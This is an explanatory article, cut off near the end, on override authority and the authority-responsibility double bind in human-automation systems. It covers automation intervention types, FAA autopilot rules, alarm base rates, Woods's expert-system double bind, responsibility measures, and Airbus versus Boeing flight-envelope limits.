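# Override authority and the authority-responsibility double bind in human-automation systems

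## What are authority, responsibility and override?

When a person and an automatic system control the same process, their commands can conflict. An override occurs when one makes its command prevail over the other's. Pilots override autopilots and drivers override cruise control. Automatic systems also override people. For example, anti-lock brakes ease off a wheel while the driver is still pressing the pedal, and a safety system in a chemical plant shuts a valve that an operator has left open. Designers and regulators have to decide who should have this power in aircraft, power stations, trains, hospitals and cars, and more recently in software that helps officials make decisions about people. They also have to decide who is responsible for the outcome, since a machine cannot be held responsible.

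The words in this debate are ordinary ones with narrower meanings than usual.

### Control, ability, authority and responsibility

*Control* is the power to influence a situation so that it develops as the controller prefers. It normally runs as a loop in which the controller perceives the state of the process, chooses an action, carries it out and perceives the result. A driver who looks down at a phone for two seconds is still steering, but the loop is open because what happens on the road during that time can't affect the steering.

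*Ability* means the skill, information, time and tools needed to act well. Even an excellent driver may lack the ability to avoid a collision if they have only a third of a second to act.

*Authority* is permission to act, and it comes in two kinds. *Control authority* is what a person or machine may do to the controlled process. *Change authority* is the power to change who has control, for example by disconnecting an autopilot. A system can have a lot of one and almost none of the other. For example, a car's automation may steer and brake for an hour but only be able to suggest, on a display, that the driver switch modes. Designers usually fix both kinds long before anyone uses the machine.

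*Responsibility* covers both the duty assigned before an event and the accountability imposed after it. The division of duties beforehand tends to be vague. Commonly, the manufacturer is responsible for the machine behaving correctly by the standards of the time, and the operator for using it as the manual describes. Afterwards, a court may divide responsibility into percentages. What the operator felt responsible for during the event can differ from both the assigned duty and the court's division.

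A driving lesson in a car with dual controls involves authority, responsibility and override. The learner steers and works the pedals, and so has most of the control but little ability. The instructor has control authority over a second brake pedal, and nearly all the change authority, because the instructor can end the learner's turn at any moment. The instructor also has the main responsibility for keeping the lesson safe, and after a collision people will ask why the instructor did not brake. If the learner accelerates towards a junction and the instructor brakes with the second pedal, that is an override. If the car had no second pedal but the instructor had the same responsibility, the lesson would break the usual rule of thumb that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.

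A person's formal authority can differ from their practical power. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short and influential paper on industrial control rooms, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators were able to override the automation, but evidently did not have their managers' approval.

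Confusion about who has control is a separate problem, and it is worst during a handover. If the driver believes the automation is steering while the software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers. If both try to steer, their commands conflict. A person may also press the button that requests a handover and think the handover is complete when the machine has not accepted it.

### What each side can do to the other

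A machine can interfere with a person's command gently or completely. The table sets out the steps, with the person's possible answers beside them.

| What the machine does | What becomes of the person's command | Everyday example | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | It goes through unchanged | A collision warning in a car | Ignore |
| Ask for confirmation | It waits for a second act | A computer's prompt before it erases a file | Confirm |
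| Resist with force | It goes through if the person pushes harder | An accelerator pedal that stiffens above the speed limit | Overpower |
| Block | It has no effect until sensors register a stated condition | A microwave oven that will not start with its door open | Meet the condition, or isolate |
| Limit | It takes effect only up to a ceiling | A speed limiter | Disconnect if there is a switch, otherwise isolate |
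| Take over | The machine's own command replaces it | Automatic emergency braking | Overpower or disconnect, where the design allows |
| Lock out | It has no effect, whatever the person does, until the machine releases control | A phone that rejects all passcodes for some minutes after several wrong ones | Wait, or isolate |

A *soft limit* warns or resists, but the operator can exceed it. The operator cannot exceed a *hard limit* while the function is active. An *interlock* is the logic behind a block. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris compared design philosophies in aircraft and cars, and described the underlying question as "who has the ultimate power of veto, human or technology?" They counted anti-lock brakes as hard automation, because the system intervenes based only on its assessment of the vehicle's dynamics, and cruise control as soft, because the driver decides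 when to set it and can resume control at any time. According to them, Airbus and Boeing gave opposite answers to this question for the limits on their airliners. They also allowed that hard and soft may be ends of a continuum.

The table supports that caution. Its rows run roughly from mild to severe interventions, but a more severe intervention does not always leave the person with less power. An emergency brake that briefly takes over completely may still let the driver cancel it with the accelerator, while a speed limiter without a switch does much less but gives the driver no way to override it.

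The person's options differ in the state they leave the machine in. Ignoring a warning or confirming a command leaves the machine working as before. Overpowering the machine opposes one action while the function stays engaged. Disconnecting is a use of change authority, in which the person ends the function through a control the designer provided for that purpose. Isolating means switching off or bypassing a protective function so that it cannot act, and the function can easily stay isolated after the situation that prompted it has ended.

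Aviation regulators distinguish overpowering an automated function from disconnecting it. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers seeking approval of autopilots and automatic thrust, defines an override as a crew action intended "to prevent, oppose, or alter" what an engaged function is doing, without first disengaging it. The definition covers only crew actions and depends on intent, so a pilot who pulls hard on the control column but fails to overcome the autopilot has still overridden it in the FAA's sense. In the broader sense, which requires one command to prevail, this is only an attempted override.

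Under the same guidance, 25 pounds of force at the column or wheel counts as a significant override on some aircraft types outside the approach to landing, and the autopilot should then disengage by itself. It should not disengage because a pilot bumps the column while getting into the seat. Manufacturers may also build an autopilot that stays engaged under force, but then the pilot's effort against it must not create a hazard, even if the pilot abruptly lets go.

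The binding US rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), sets separate requirements for disconnecting an autopilot and overriding it, and manufacturers must meet both. Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent, and the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew push against it. Isolating the autopilot does not count as disconnecting it, because the FAA does not accept circuit breakers as a means of disengagement.

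In oil, gas and chemical plants, "override" has taken on a broader meaning. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, a trade reference, groups bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting under a single entry, which covers any action or facility that prevents all or part of a safety system from working. A plant technician who reports an override may therefore mean what a pilot would call pulling the breaker. This makes accident reports from different industries easy to misread.

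### From sensor to logic to actuator

A *protective function* is automation that warns, resists, blocks or acts to prevent a hazard. It consists of a sensor that measures something, logic that compares the measurement with a rule, and an actuator that responds. In a storage tank, these might be a float that measures the level, a controller that compares the level with a maximum, and a valve that closes the inlet. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standard for safety systems in the process industries, counts every device from the sensors to the "final elements" as part of the system. The FAA likewise includes sensors, computers, power supplies, actuators and wiring in its definition of an autopilot.

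An override can act at any of these links, and the choice of link matters.

A person can tamper with the sensor by taping down the switch that registers a closed door or wedging a float in place. The logic still works correctly, but on false information, as does any other function that reads the same sensor.

In the logic, a person can change the threshold or bypass the comparison. Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, describes a bypass under the IEC standard as blocking the logic while readings and alarms still reach the operator and the final element stays in its normal position. With such a bypass, the tank's operator would see the level climb and hear the alarm, but the valve would stay open.

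At the actuator, a person can turn the valve by hand or hold a lever against its motor. The control logic keeps issuing its own command, which may take effect as soon as the person lets go.

A machine overrides a person through the same chain. Young and colleagues point out that hard and soft automation use similar sensors and control devices. In a hard design, the computer checks the pilot's input against the assumed situation and, if necessary, substitutes its own action before anything reaches the control surfaces. In a soft design, the computer makes much the same assessment and gives feedback, but passes the input on if the pilot persists. The difference between an aircraft that stops its pilot and one that only resists can therefore lie almost entirely in the middle link, where the computer decides what to do with the input.

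Designers also choose what the logic checks. Bainbridge noted that machine checks on human error range from simple hardware interlocks to complex computation during operation. She recommended checking the effects of actions rather than the actions themselves, except where people must follow a specific sequence, because a check on effects makes no assumption about the operator's strategy. An interlock that requires steps in one order will block an operator who has found another safe way to the same result.

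### Unneeded and missed activations

Because a protective function's logic responds to measurements and not to the hazard itself, the function can act when there is no hazard (an *unneeded activation*) or fail to act when there is one (a *missed activation*). With the same sensors, a more sensitive threshold reduces missed activations but increases unneeded ones.

Even a very good protective function can act mostly when there is no hazard. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses of a machine, and that the function catches 99% of hazards but also acts in 1 of every 1,000 safe uses. In 10 million uses there are 1,000 hazards, and the function catches 990 of them. It also acts in 9,999 of the 9,999,000 safe uses. About 91% of its 10,989 activations are therefore unneeded.

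The second column below, also using invented numbers, shows a less sensitive setting that catches 80% of hazards but acts in only 1 of every 10,000 safe uses.

| In 10 million uses (invented figures) | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 990 | 800 |
| Missed activations | 10 | 200 |
| Unneeded activations | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of activations that are unneeded | 91% | 56% |

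The change removes nine-tenths of the unneeded activations but raises the number of missed ones from 10 to 200. More than half of the remaining activations are still unneeded because the hazard is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) shows analytically that the same can happen in cars. Even with a sensitive alarm and few false alarms, the probability of a collision given an alarm can be quite low because collisions are so uncommon.

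This makes the power to override valuable to the operator. Under the sensitive setting, someone who overrode every activation would be right about ten times in eleven. The harm from an unneeded activation depends on what the function does. An unneeded chime is briefly irritating, but an unneeded block or takeover can be dangerous. Young and colleagues describe a driver who is halfway through overtaking when an oncoming car appears, and whose speed limiter then prevents the acceleration needed to get out of its way.

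Overriding every activation would also defeat the 990 that were needed. On the invented figures, overriding everything does less harm than overriding nothing only if an unneeded activation does more than about a tenth as much harm as the hazard. An unneeded warning of a fatal collision plainly does less harm than that. To pick out the one activation in eleven that matters, the operator needs ability, meaning time to think and a source of information other than the sensor that triggered the function. Often the operator has neither. Bainbridge observed that when a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

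*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person and an automatic alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the rate of false alarms is fairly low. Above that rate, people can come to ignore the alarm with experience, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which they link to monitoring failures, and "disuse" for neglect of automation, which commonly begins with false alarms. An operator can disuse a device by dismissing its activations out of habit, and misuse the same device by trusting its silence, even when it has failed to activate and the panel shows nothing to override.

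## What is the authority-responsibility double bind?

An operator is in a double bind when they are held responsible for an outcome but cannot in practice overrule the machine that shapes it. Such operators usually have a formal way to override it, such as a switch or the right to refuse a recommendation. But using the override can have bad consequences for them, and they often have little information when they must decide.

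The idea came from work on expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' knowledge to diagnose a fault or disease and recommend what to do.

### Woods's computer consultant

David Woods, then at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, set out the problem in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) by describing a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, the program decides what data it needs and asks for them, and the user finds and enters each item. The program offers a solution, and may justify it if asked. The user then acts on the solution or overrides it. Woods left readers to judge how typical this was, but noted that developers had already built similar expert systems.

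His argument starts with how people build such a program. They judge it by whether its solutions are usually right, so they put their effort into its reasoning and typically leave the user to gather the data and carry out the decision. The user becomes a link between the program and the world, and the program controls the session.

Because the program is usually but not always right, the user, who is responsible for the result, also has to catch its errors. In principle the user has the authority to override, but by this stage the only practical options are to accept the solution or reject it. Woods saw a danger that users would stop separating good solutions from bad ones and settle into one of two habits. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too severe, the user may never override the program, and so give up a decision they are still responsible for. Or the user may always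 reject the program's output, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable.

Woods contrasted this with calling in a human specialist. People who refer a problem to a specialist generally pass on authority and responsibility together. A computer consultant takes over much of the authority but leaves all of the responsibility with the person using it.

Designers at the time tended to see rejection as a problem with the user. Some even suggested letting physicians enter facts they considered important but the program would not use. Woods thought rejection more often resulted from how the designers had divided the work. In his example, borrowed from integrated circuit design, a program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to finish the job, but doesn't know why the program placed the parts where it did and has to rethink the whole problem.

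A careful user could solve each problem independently and compare the two answers. Woods objected that this duplicates the program's work without adding a different kind of check. The user must also still choose between the answers and take responsibility for the choice, so he argued that the double bind remains. He preferred programs that give the user evidence to weigh over programs that give an answer to accept or reject.

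Woods wrote that others had already observed the double bind. He cited Fitter and Sime (1980) on decision aids that offered solutions without using AI, and the Hoogovens Report (1976) on control automation whose designers had neglected the operator's new role as a supervisor. He gave these observations one sentence and no figures. The 1985 article is mainly an argument about how a design is likely to affect its users, and does not measure how often they never override the machine or always reject its solutions.

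### Procedures and distant managers

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) widened the idea by defining the double bind as a situation in which practitioners are responsible for the outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. This definition does not require a computer, so managers who control work from a distance through detailed rules can also put their staff in a double bind.

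Their main example came from Hirschhorn's (1993) study of a nuclear power plant. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed and comprehensive procedures. This plant's managers went further and required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not foreseen. Staff were in the wrong if they broke a procedure, even an inadequate one, and also if they followed an inadequate procedure and the job went badly. Waiting for formal permission to deviate would have slowed the work substantially. Some staff held licences and could be personally fined for errors.

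The workers responded with what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This gave them back some practical authority but no protection if an unofficial change went wrong. The plant had an official way to correct procedures, but it was cumbersome. Woods and colleagues found this unsurprising, because management might have seemed to undermine its own policy if it granted changes easily.

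They then applied the same reasoning to the user of an expert system, who can be faulted in hindsight for rejecting a correct solution, for following a faulty one, or for rightly distrusting a solution but failing to solve the problem alone. Labelling the machine's output as "advice" does not change this. Studies of nuclear operators working from paper instructions, in both simulated and real accidents, found similar errors. Some operators followed the instructions when they needed to do something else, while others saw that the instructions did not fit but adapted them badly. If managers punish both errors, the operator has no safe choice.

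People usually make these judgements when they already know the outcome. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) in which anaesthesiologists rated the care in cases that differed only in outcome. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as up to standard when it was neutral. In related experiments, people who knew how an event had ended overestimated what they would have foreseen, even after being warned about this tendency. An operator therefore can't count on others to judge an override by what could be known at the time.

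Woods and colleagues called the research on splitting authority from responsibility "limited but consistent". It found that the split makes organisations worse at handling surprises that go beyond their planned routines. This doesn't imply that the split does harm in everyday work, where following the procedure or the machine is usually right.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

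Billings (1991) based his approach to automation on the premise that people who remain responsible for safe operation must keep effective authority over it. The rule of thumb from the driving lesson also requires ability, so a person should answer only for the part of the control they are both permitted and able to exercise.

Staff at the nuclear plant had more responsibility than authority, since they often knew what to do but did not have permission to do it. The user of Woods's consultant has the authority to reject any solution but often can't tell which ones to reject. More discretion would have helped the plant's staff, but it does little for someone who has no basis for using it.

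Ability can also change during a single task. A driver who can supervise an automated car on an empty road may be unable to do so when another car swerves in front, even though the driver is still allowed to take over. So a system that meets the rule when a designer checks it can break it a few seconds later.

However, people also tend to blame someone who could have helped and did not, so giving an operator an override tends to increase their responsibility, even if the override is of little practical use.

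### How blame changes the decision

A simple model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows how blame can produce both of the habits that Woods described. Suppose that a wrong choice costs the operator C, whether they accept a bad solution or override a good one. A wrong override also brings blame, which costs a further B. Let p be the operator's probability that the machine is wrong. Accepting the solution then costs pC on average, and overriding it costs (1 − p)(C + B). Overriding pays only if

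p > (C + B) / (2C + B).

Without blame, the operator should override whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right, which is a threshold of 0.5. If blame is three times as bad as the error itself (B = 3C), the threshold rises to 0.8.

Suppose the organisation instead blames operators who accept a bad solution. The expected loss is p(C + B) from accepting and (1 − p)C from overriding, so the threshold becomes C / (2C + B). With B = 3C, it falls to 0.2.

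| Size of blame (invented figures) | Override pays above this p if wrong overrides attract blame | Override pays above this p if wrong compliance attracts blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B = C | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B = 3C | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B = 8C | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Suppose an operator thinks the machine's solution is 70% likely to be wrong, and a wrong decision does harm C. The expected harm is 0.7C if the operator accepts the solution and 0.3C if the operator overrides it. But if a wrong override also brings blame equivalent to 3C, and wrongly accepting brings none, the operator's own expected loss from overriding is 0.3 × (C + 3C) = 1.2C. The operator then does better to accept, even though this more than doubles the expected harm.

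The shift in threshold matters most to operators with weak evidence. Suppose the available clues always leave p between 0.25 and 0.75. Without blame, the operator will override some solutions and accept others. With a threshold of 0.8 the operator never overrides, and with a threshold of 0.2 the operator always does. These are the two habits from Woods's article, and an operator can have either one without being lazy or hostile to computers.

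If the organisation blames both kinds of mistake equally, the threshold returns to 0.5. Blame then adds no bias to the operator's decisions, although every mistake has worse consequences for the operator.

The model has so far assumed that an override always works when the machine is wrong, but in practice the operator may fail too. Suppose that an override succeeds three times in four, and that a failed one again adds 3C in blame to the loss of C from the error. If the operator is certain that the machine is wrong, accepting leads to a loss of C, and overriding leads to an expected loss of a quarter of 4C, which is also C. The operator therefore gains nothing by overriding. If the chance of success is any lower, overriding is worse for the operator, even when it would prevent most of the errors.

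Real operators do not calculate like this, and they may fail to override for reasons other than fear of blame. People who share a task with others tend to feel less responsible for it, and according to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, this also happens when they share the task with an automatic system. An operator who feels less responsible may not look for errors at all, so p never rises.

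### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Having final authority does not guarantee that a person influences the outcome. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that influence. It separates role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Calling the latter "causal share" makes it easier to distinguish from blame.

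The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Let Z be the final action and Y everything that the machine has sensed, concluded and recommended. The human's causal share is

H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine did. If the machine's output always settles the final action, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the machine's output tells us nothing about the final action, the share is 1.

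Suppose a machine recommends rejecting half of all applications. An operator who always follows it has a causal share of 0. If the operator departs from the machine's recommendations at random in one case out of ten, the share is about 47%. With one departure in a hundred, it is about 8%. Operators who rarely disagree can therefore have a larger share than one might expect, but the share approaches 0 as the rate of disagreement does.

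Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human decides whether to engage each object and can always override the machine's classification. In their main example, one object in five is a target. The human and the machine observe different signals but weigh the possible mistakes in the same way. The human also knows how good the machine is and uses its output optimally. Douer and Meyer found that the human's share depended mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's, where sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the human's, the human's share fell below 20%. At more than three times, it was close to zero, though the human still made every final decision.

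Douer and Meyer's model gave the human the same share of responsibility whether the human had to approve each engagement or only had the chance to stop it. They note that the model ignores time. This is a serious omission for overrides, because a person who has two seconds to stop an action is much less able to prevent it than one whose approval the machine must wait for.

Under this measure, an operator who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin gets a causal share of 100%, while an expert who checks every recommendation and finds them all correct gets zero. A low share therefore does not prove that the person was unable to intervene, and a high share does not mean that they did any good. The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who caused a particular accident.

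### Comparing the measure with people's judgements

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments on how people actually behave. In the first, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half a hard one. All of them worked with both a strong classifier, right about 87% of the time, and a weak one, right about 69% of the time. A student working alone who made the best use of the lengths would have matched the strong classifier in the easy version and the weak one in the hard version.

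| Student's task | Classifier | Causal share with the best use of the classifier | Measured causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. Students with the hard task should have left almost everything to the strong classifier, but they overestimated their own ability and intervened far too often. As a result, they and the classifier together did worse than the classifier would have done alone. This is a different failure from the double bind, since these students used their authority freely.

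In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two strong classifiers. One was set to weigh mistakes the same way as the students' scoring. The other had a far more sensitive threshold and showed red for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. The students' measured share was 43% with the matched classifier and 85% with the sensitive one. The best possible strategy also gave a high share with the sensitive classifier, 73%. A person can thus have good reason to overrule a machine that is better at telling cases apart, if its designers weighed missed and unneeded activations differently from the person.

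In both experiments the students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with the measured share. The students also rated the responsibility of another person in the same situation. Douer and Meyer report that the two sets of ratings were similar, but they normalised the scores before comparing them, so it is hard to tell whether people hold others to a higher standard overall.

A small workplace study suggests that they may. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examined a cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. If the sensor is faulty and the tank still holds milk, the detergent ruins the milk. By the factory's figures, the sensors produce about 3,900 alerts in a working month, and one of them is false. The operator can leave the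 control room and climb up to look inside the tank, but this delays production by 15 minutes.

A ruined tank costs 5,040 shekels on average and a needless check costs 750. Even when the operator suspects that the tank isn't empty, there is still about a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Complying with the alert then costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking costs about 748. The best strategy is therefore to comply with every alert, which gives the operator a causal share of zero.

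The researchers then asked five employees to judge three imagined incidents. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the story had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the chief financial officer and the quality manager gave similar scores. In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Most of the five thought this was the right thing to do, but the supervisor and the financial officer, who had held the operator responsible for obeying the false alert, also held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay caused by questioning a correct one.

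The researchers call these answers anecdotal. The supervisor also had a point, since the operator in the first story could have called a colleague who had filled the tank half an hour earlier, an option the calculation left out. With about 144 alerts a day, however, calling about each one would hardly be worthwhile. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that the public similarly blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

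### Is formal authority enough if the operator is well trained?

One objection is that the double bind is just a training problem, since operators have the right to override and those who understand both the process and the machine will know when to use it. The experiments give this some support. Students with the easy task and the weak classifier had a measured share of 85%, against a best possible 87%, so people with enough ability used their formal authority almost exactly as they should. In the blame model, training can also help by pushing p towards 0 or 1, so that the operator is often sure enough to pass even a high threshold, and by making a takeover more likely to succeed.

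But training does not lower the threshold for overriding. An operator who is 70% sure the machine is wrong will still hesitate if a mistaken override could end their career, however well they have learned to estimate that probability. Lowering the threshold is up to the people who assign blame, and the experiments on hindsight suggest they will find it difficult. Training would not have solved the problem at the nuclear plant either, where licensed staff could see that a procedure was inadequate but had no permission to depart from it.

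Operators' skills also fade when a machine does their work. Woods argued that users need some expertise to catch a machine's errors, and that people develop and keep expertise by doing the work themselves. Initial training is therefore not enough, and operators would need regular practice at the task. Woods admitted that very little was known about how well people could filter another decision-maker's solutions or what level of expertise they needed, so his article does not show how much practice would be enough.

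In some jobs, training can also do little to help people detect the machine's errors. No course would have given the dairy operator a better way to tell from the control room whether a tank was empty. A good course could have taught the operator to trust the machine nearly always, as it could have taught the students who intervened too often. Many of today's AI decision systems may put their users in the same position. An employer can reasonably train people to comply in this way, but it is then hard to justify holding them responsible for the rare error they have learned not to look for.

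## Should a flight limit stop the pilot or only resist?

Every airliner has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. If the pilot pulls up too hard at high speed, the load can damage the structure. Engineers express this load as a load factor, a multiple of the aircraft's weight, which is 1 g in level flight. Large airliners typically have a design limit of 2.5 g, and US rules require the structure to survive 1.5 times that limit, about 3.8 g.

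On older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the cockpit controls to the control surfaces, and the pilot can usually exceed these limits by ignoring the warnings and pulling harder. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's inputs and move the surfaces, so software can block a command. Airbus built hard limits into the A320, which entered service in 1988, while Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. Both companies have kept the same approach on later fly-by-wire aircraft.

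### What full back stick does in an Airbus

An Airbus pilot flies with a small sidestick next to the seat. As long as the aircraft's systems are working, the computers use a control law called normal law. Under normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a mixture of pitch rate and load factor, and when the pilot lets go, the computers roughly hold the flight path. Normal law also contains the hard limits. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), lists them for the A330-200.

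| Quantity | Hard limit in normal law, A330-200 |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps up, 0 g to +2.0 g with flaps out |
| Pitch | 30° nose up to 15° nose down |
| Bank | 67° |
| Speed | With the stick fully forward, settles 16 knots (or Mach 0.04) above the maximum operating speed |
| Angle of attack | Held at a margin below the stall |

The computers enforce the angle-of-attack limit by changing what the stick commands. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control* that once the wing reaches a set angle, the stick commands angle of attack directly. With the stick centred, the aircraft holds the angle at which the protection started. With the stick fully back, it goes to the maximum angle the software permits, which is generally below the angle that gives the most lift.

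The bank limit also has two stages. *Evaluation of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection* (Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2019) reports that an A320 banked more steeply than 33° rolls back to 33° unless the pilot holds the stick to the side, and that full sideways stick takes the bank to about 66°. Between 33° and 66°, it works much like a soft limit, although the stick does not get heavier.

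If a crew gets a warning that they are about to hit the ground, Airbus's procedure is to pull the stick fully back and set full thrust. The computers retract the speed brakes, which are panels on the wings that add drag, and hold the aircraft at its angle-of-attack limit or its load-factor limit of 2.5 g, whichever it reaches first. The load factor a wing can produce before it stalls rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft needs about √2.5, or 1.6, times its level-flight stalling speed to reach 2.5 g. Below that speed it reaches the angle-of-attack limit first, and above it the load-factor limit.

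Rogers found no approved or readily discernible way for a pilot to override these limits. In the terms used earlier, the pilot can neither overpower nor disconnect them. Airbus says on its website that the limits remain available after any single system failure, though certain multiple failures can remove some or all of them.

Airbus also had a technical reason for building in protections. A conventional aircraft tends to return to the speed the pilot has trimmed it for, and US certification rules require this. The Airbus control law instead holds the flight path and lets the speed drift if nobody adjusts the thrust. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that Airbus met the intent of the rule by using its protections to restore speed stability at the edges of the flight envelope. This explains the limits on speed and angle of attack, but not why Airbus made the limits on bank and load factor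 hard.

### How the 777 resists

Boeing kept the traditional control column and wrote software that makes the 777 feel like a conventional aircraft. The trim switches set a reference speed, and the pilot has to pull the column to fly slower or push it to fly faster.

The protections mostly work by adding force. The pilot cannot trim the aircraft to a speed below a set minimum, so flying any slower takes a continuous pull. Close to the stall, the force rises more steeply and a stick shaker vibrates the column. The pilot also has to keep pushing to stay above the maximum operating speed. If the pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel pushes back. One gap Rogers noted is that the pilot gets no indication of passing 2.5 g apart from the rising force.

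The automatic throttle can also add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, even if the crew have switched it off. *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation* (Brennan and Li, 2017) describes a rare mode that lacks this protection. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 inadvertently put their 777 into that mode, and the plane hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco.

A 777 pilot can overpower the protections by pulling or pushing harder. The pilot can also disconnect them with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, which shuts off the primary flight computers and connects the controls directly to the surfaces. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, quotes Boeing's position that the pilots "are the final authority for flying the airplane".

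### Final authority in an emergency nobody foresaw

Boeing's phrase echoes a US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, under which the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Rogers, himself an A320 captain, argued that a hard limit takes away part of this authority but none of the responsibility. This is another form of the double bind, in which the pilot may know exactly what to do but be unable to do it.

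The regulation does not settle the matter, however, because it assigns authority over a flight without specifying what an aircraft must be able to do. Every aircraft has some hard limits, and Rogers accepted that no pilot can command a 90° elevator deflection. The FAA has certified aircraft with hard limits for US airlines, so it evidently does not read the rule as requiring an override.

Rogers also relied on Charles Billings, a NASA researcher. Billings started from the premise, introduced in the discussion of the double bind, that people responsible for safety must keep effective authority, and derived principles for cockpit automation from it. The pilot must be in command, and to command effectively must be involved and informed. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must be predictable. The automation should also monitor the pilot. The pilot should know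 what the automation is going to do, and the automation should have information about what the pilot plans to do.

These principles give reasons both for and against a limit that stops the pilot. An Airbus limit is very predictable, and it is a way of monitoring the pilot. But the pilot is not fully in command of an aircraft that blocks a command, and a stick that feels the same at the limit as anywhere else does not keep the pilot well informed. Billings also thought that airline pilots might on rare occasions need to reach or exceed normal structural and engine limits to deal with a very serious problem.

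The usual example is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP crossing the Pacific in 1985. Aviation Today, a trade publication, recounts that the crew shut down the malfunctioning right outer engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached the end of its control range and disconnected. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell to 9,000 feet in about two minutes. Loads during the recovery reached 5 g, twice the design limit, and tore off the left elevator and most of the right one, but the crew landed in San Francisco.

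John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an A340 would not have got into the dive because, as its speed fell, the protections would have disconnected the function holding its altitude and let it descend to regain speed. This answer is plausible for an upset that began with a slow loss of speed under the autopilot, but it works less well for one with an outside cause, such as severe wake turbulence. Rogers pointed out that Airbus's own software includes a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its designers must have expected that an aircraft might end up outside the envelope.

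How much the extra load factor helps depends mainly on the dive. For an aircraft pulling out at constant speed V and constant load factor n, from a dive at angle γ, the height lost is

h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)].

The table applies this to an aircraft at 250 metres per second, about 490 knots. It assumes that the aircraft reaches the load factor instantly, so a real pull-out would lose more height.

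| Load factor | Height lost from a 30° dive | Height lost from a 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g (hard limit) | 1,790 ft | 6,020 ft |
| 3.5 g | 1,090 ft | 3,810 ft |
| 4.9 g | 710 ft | 2,520 ft |

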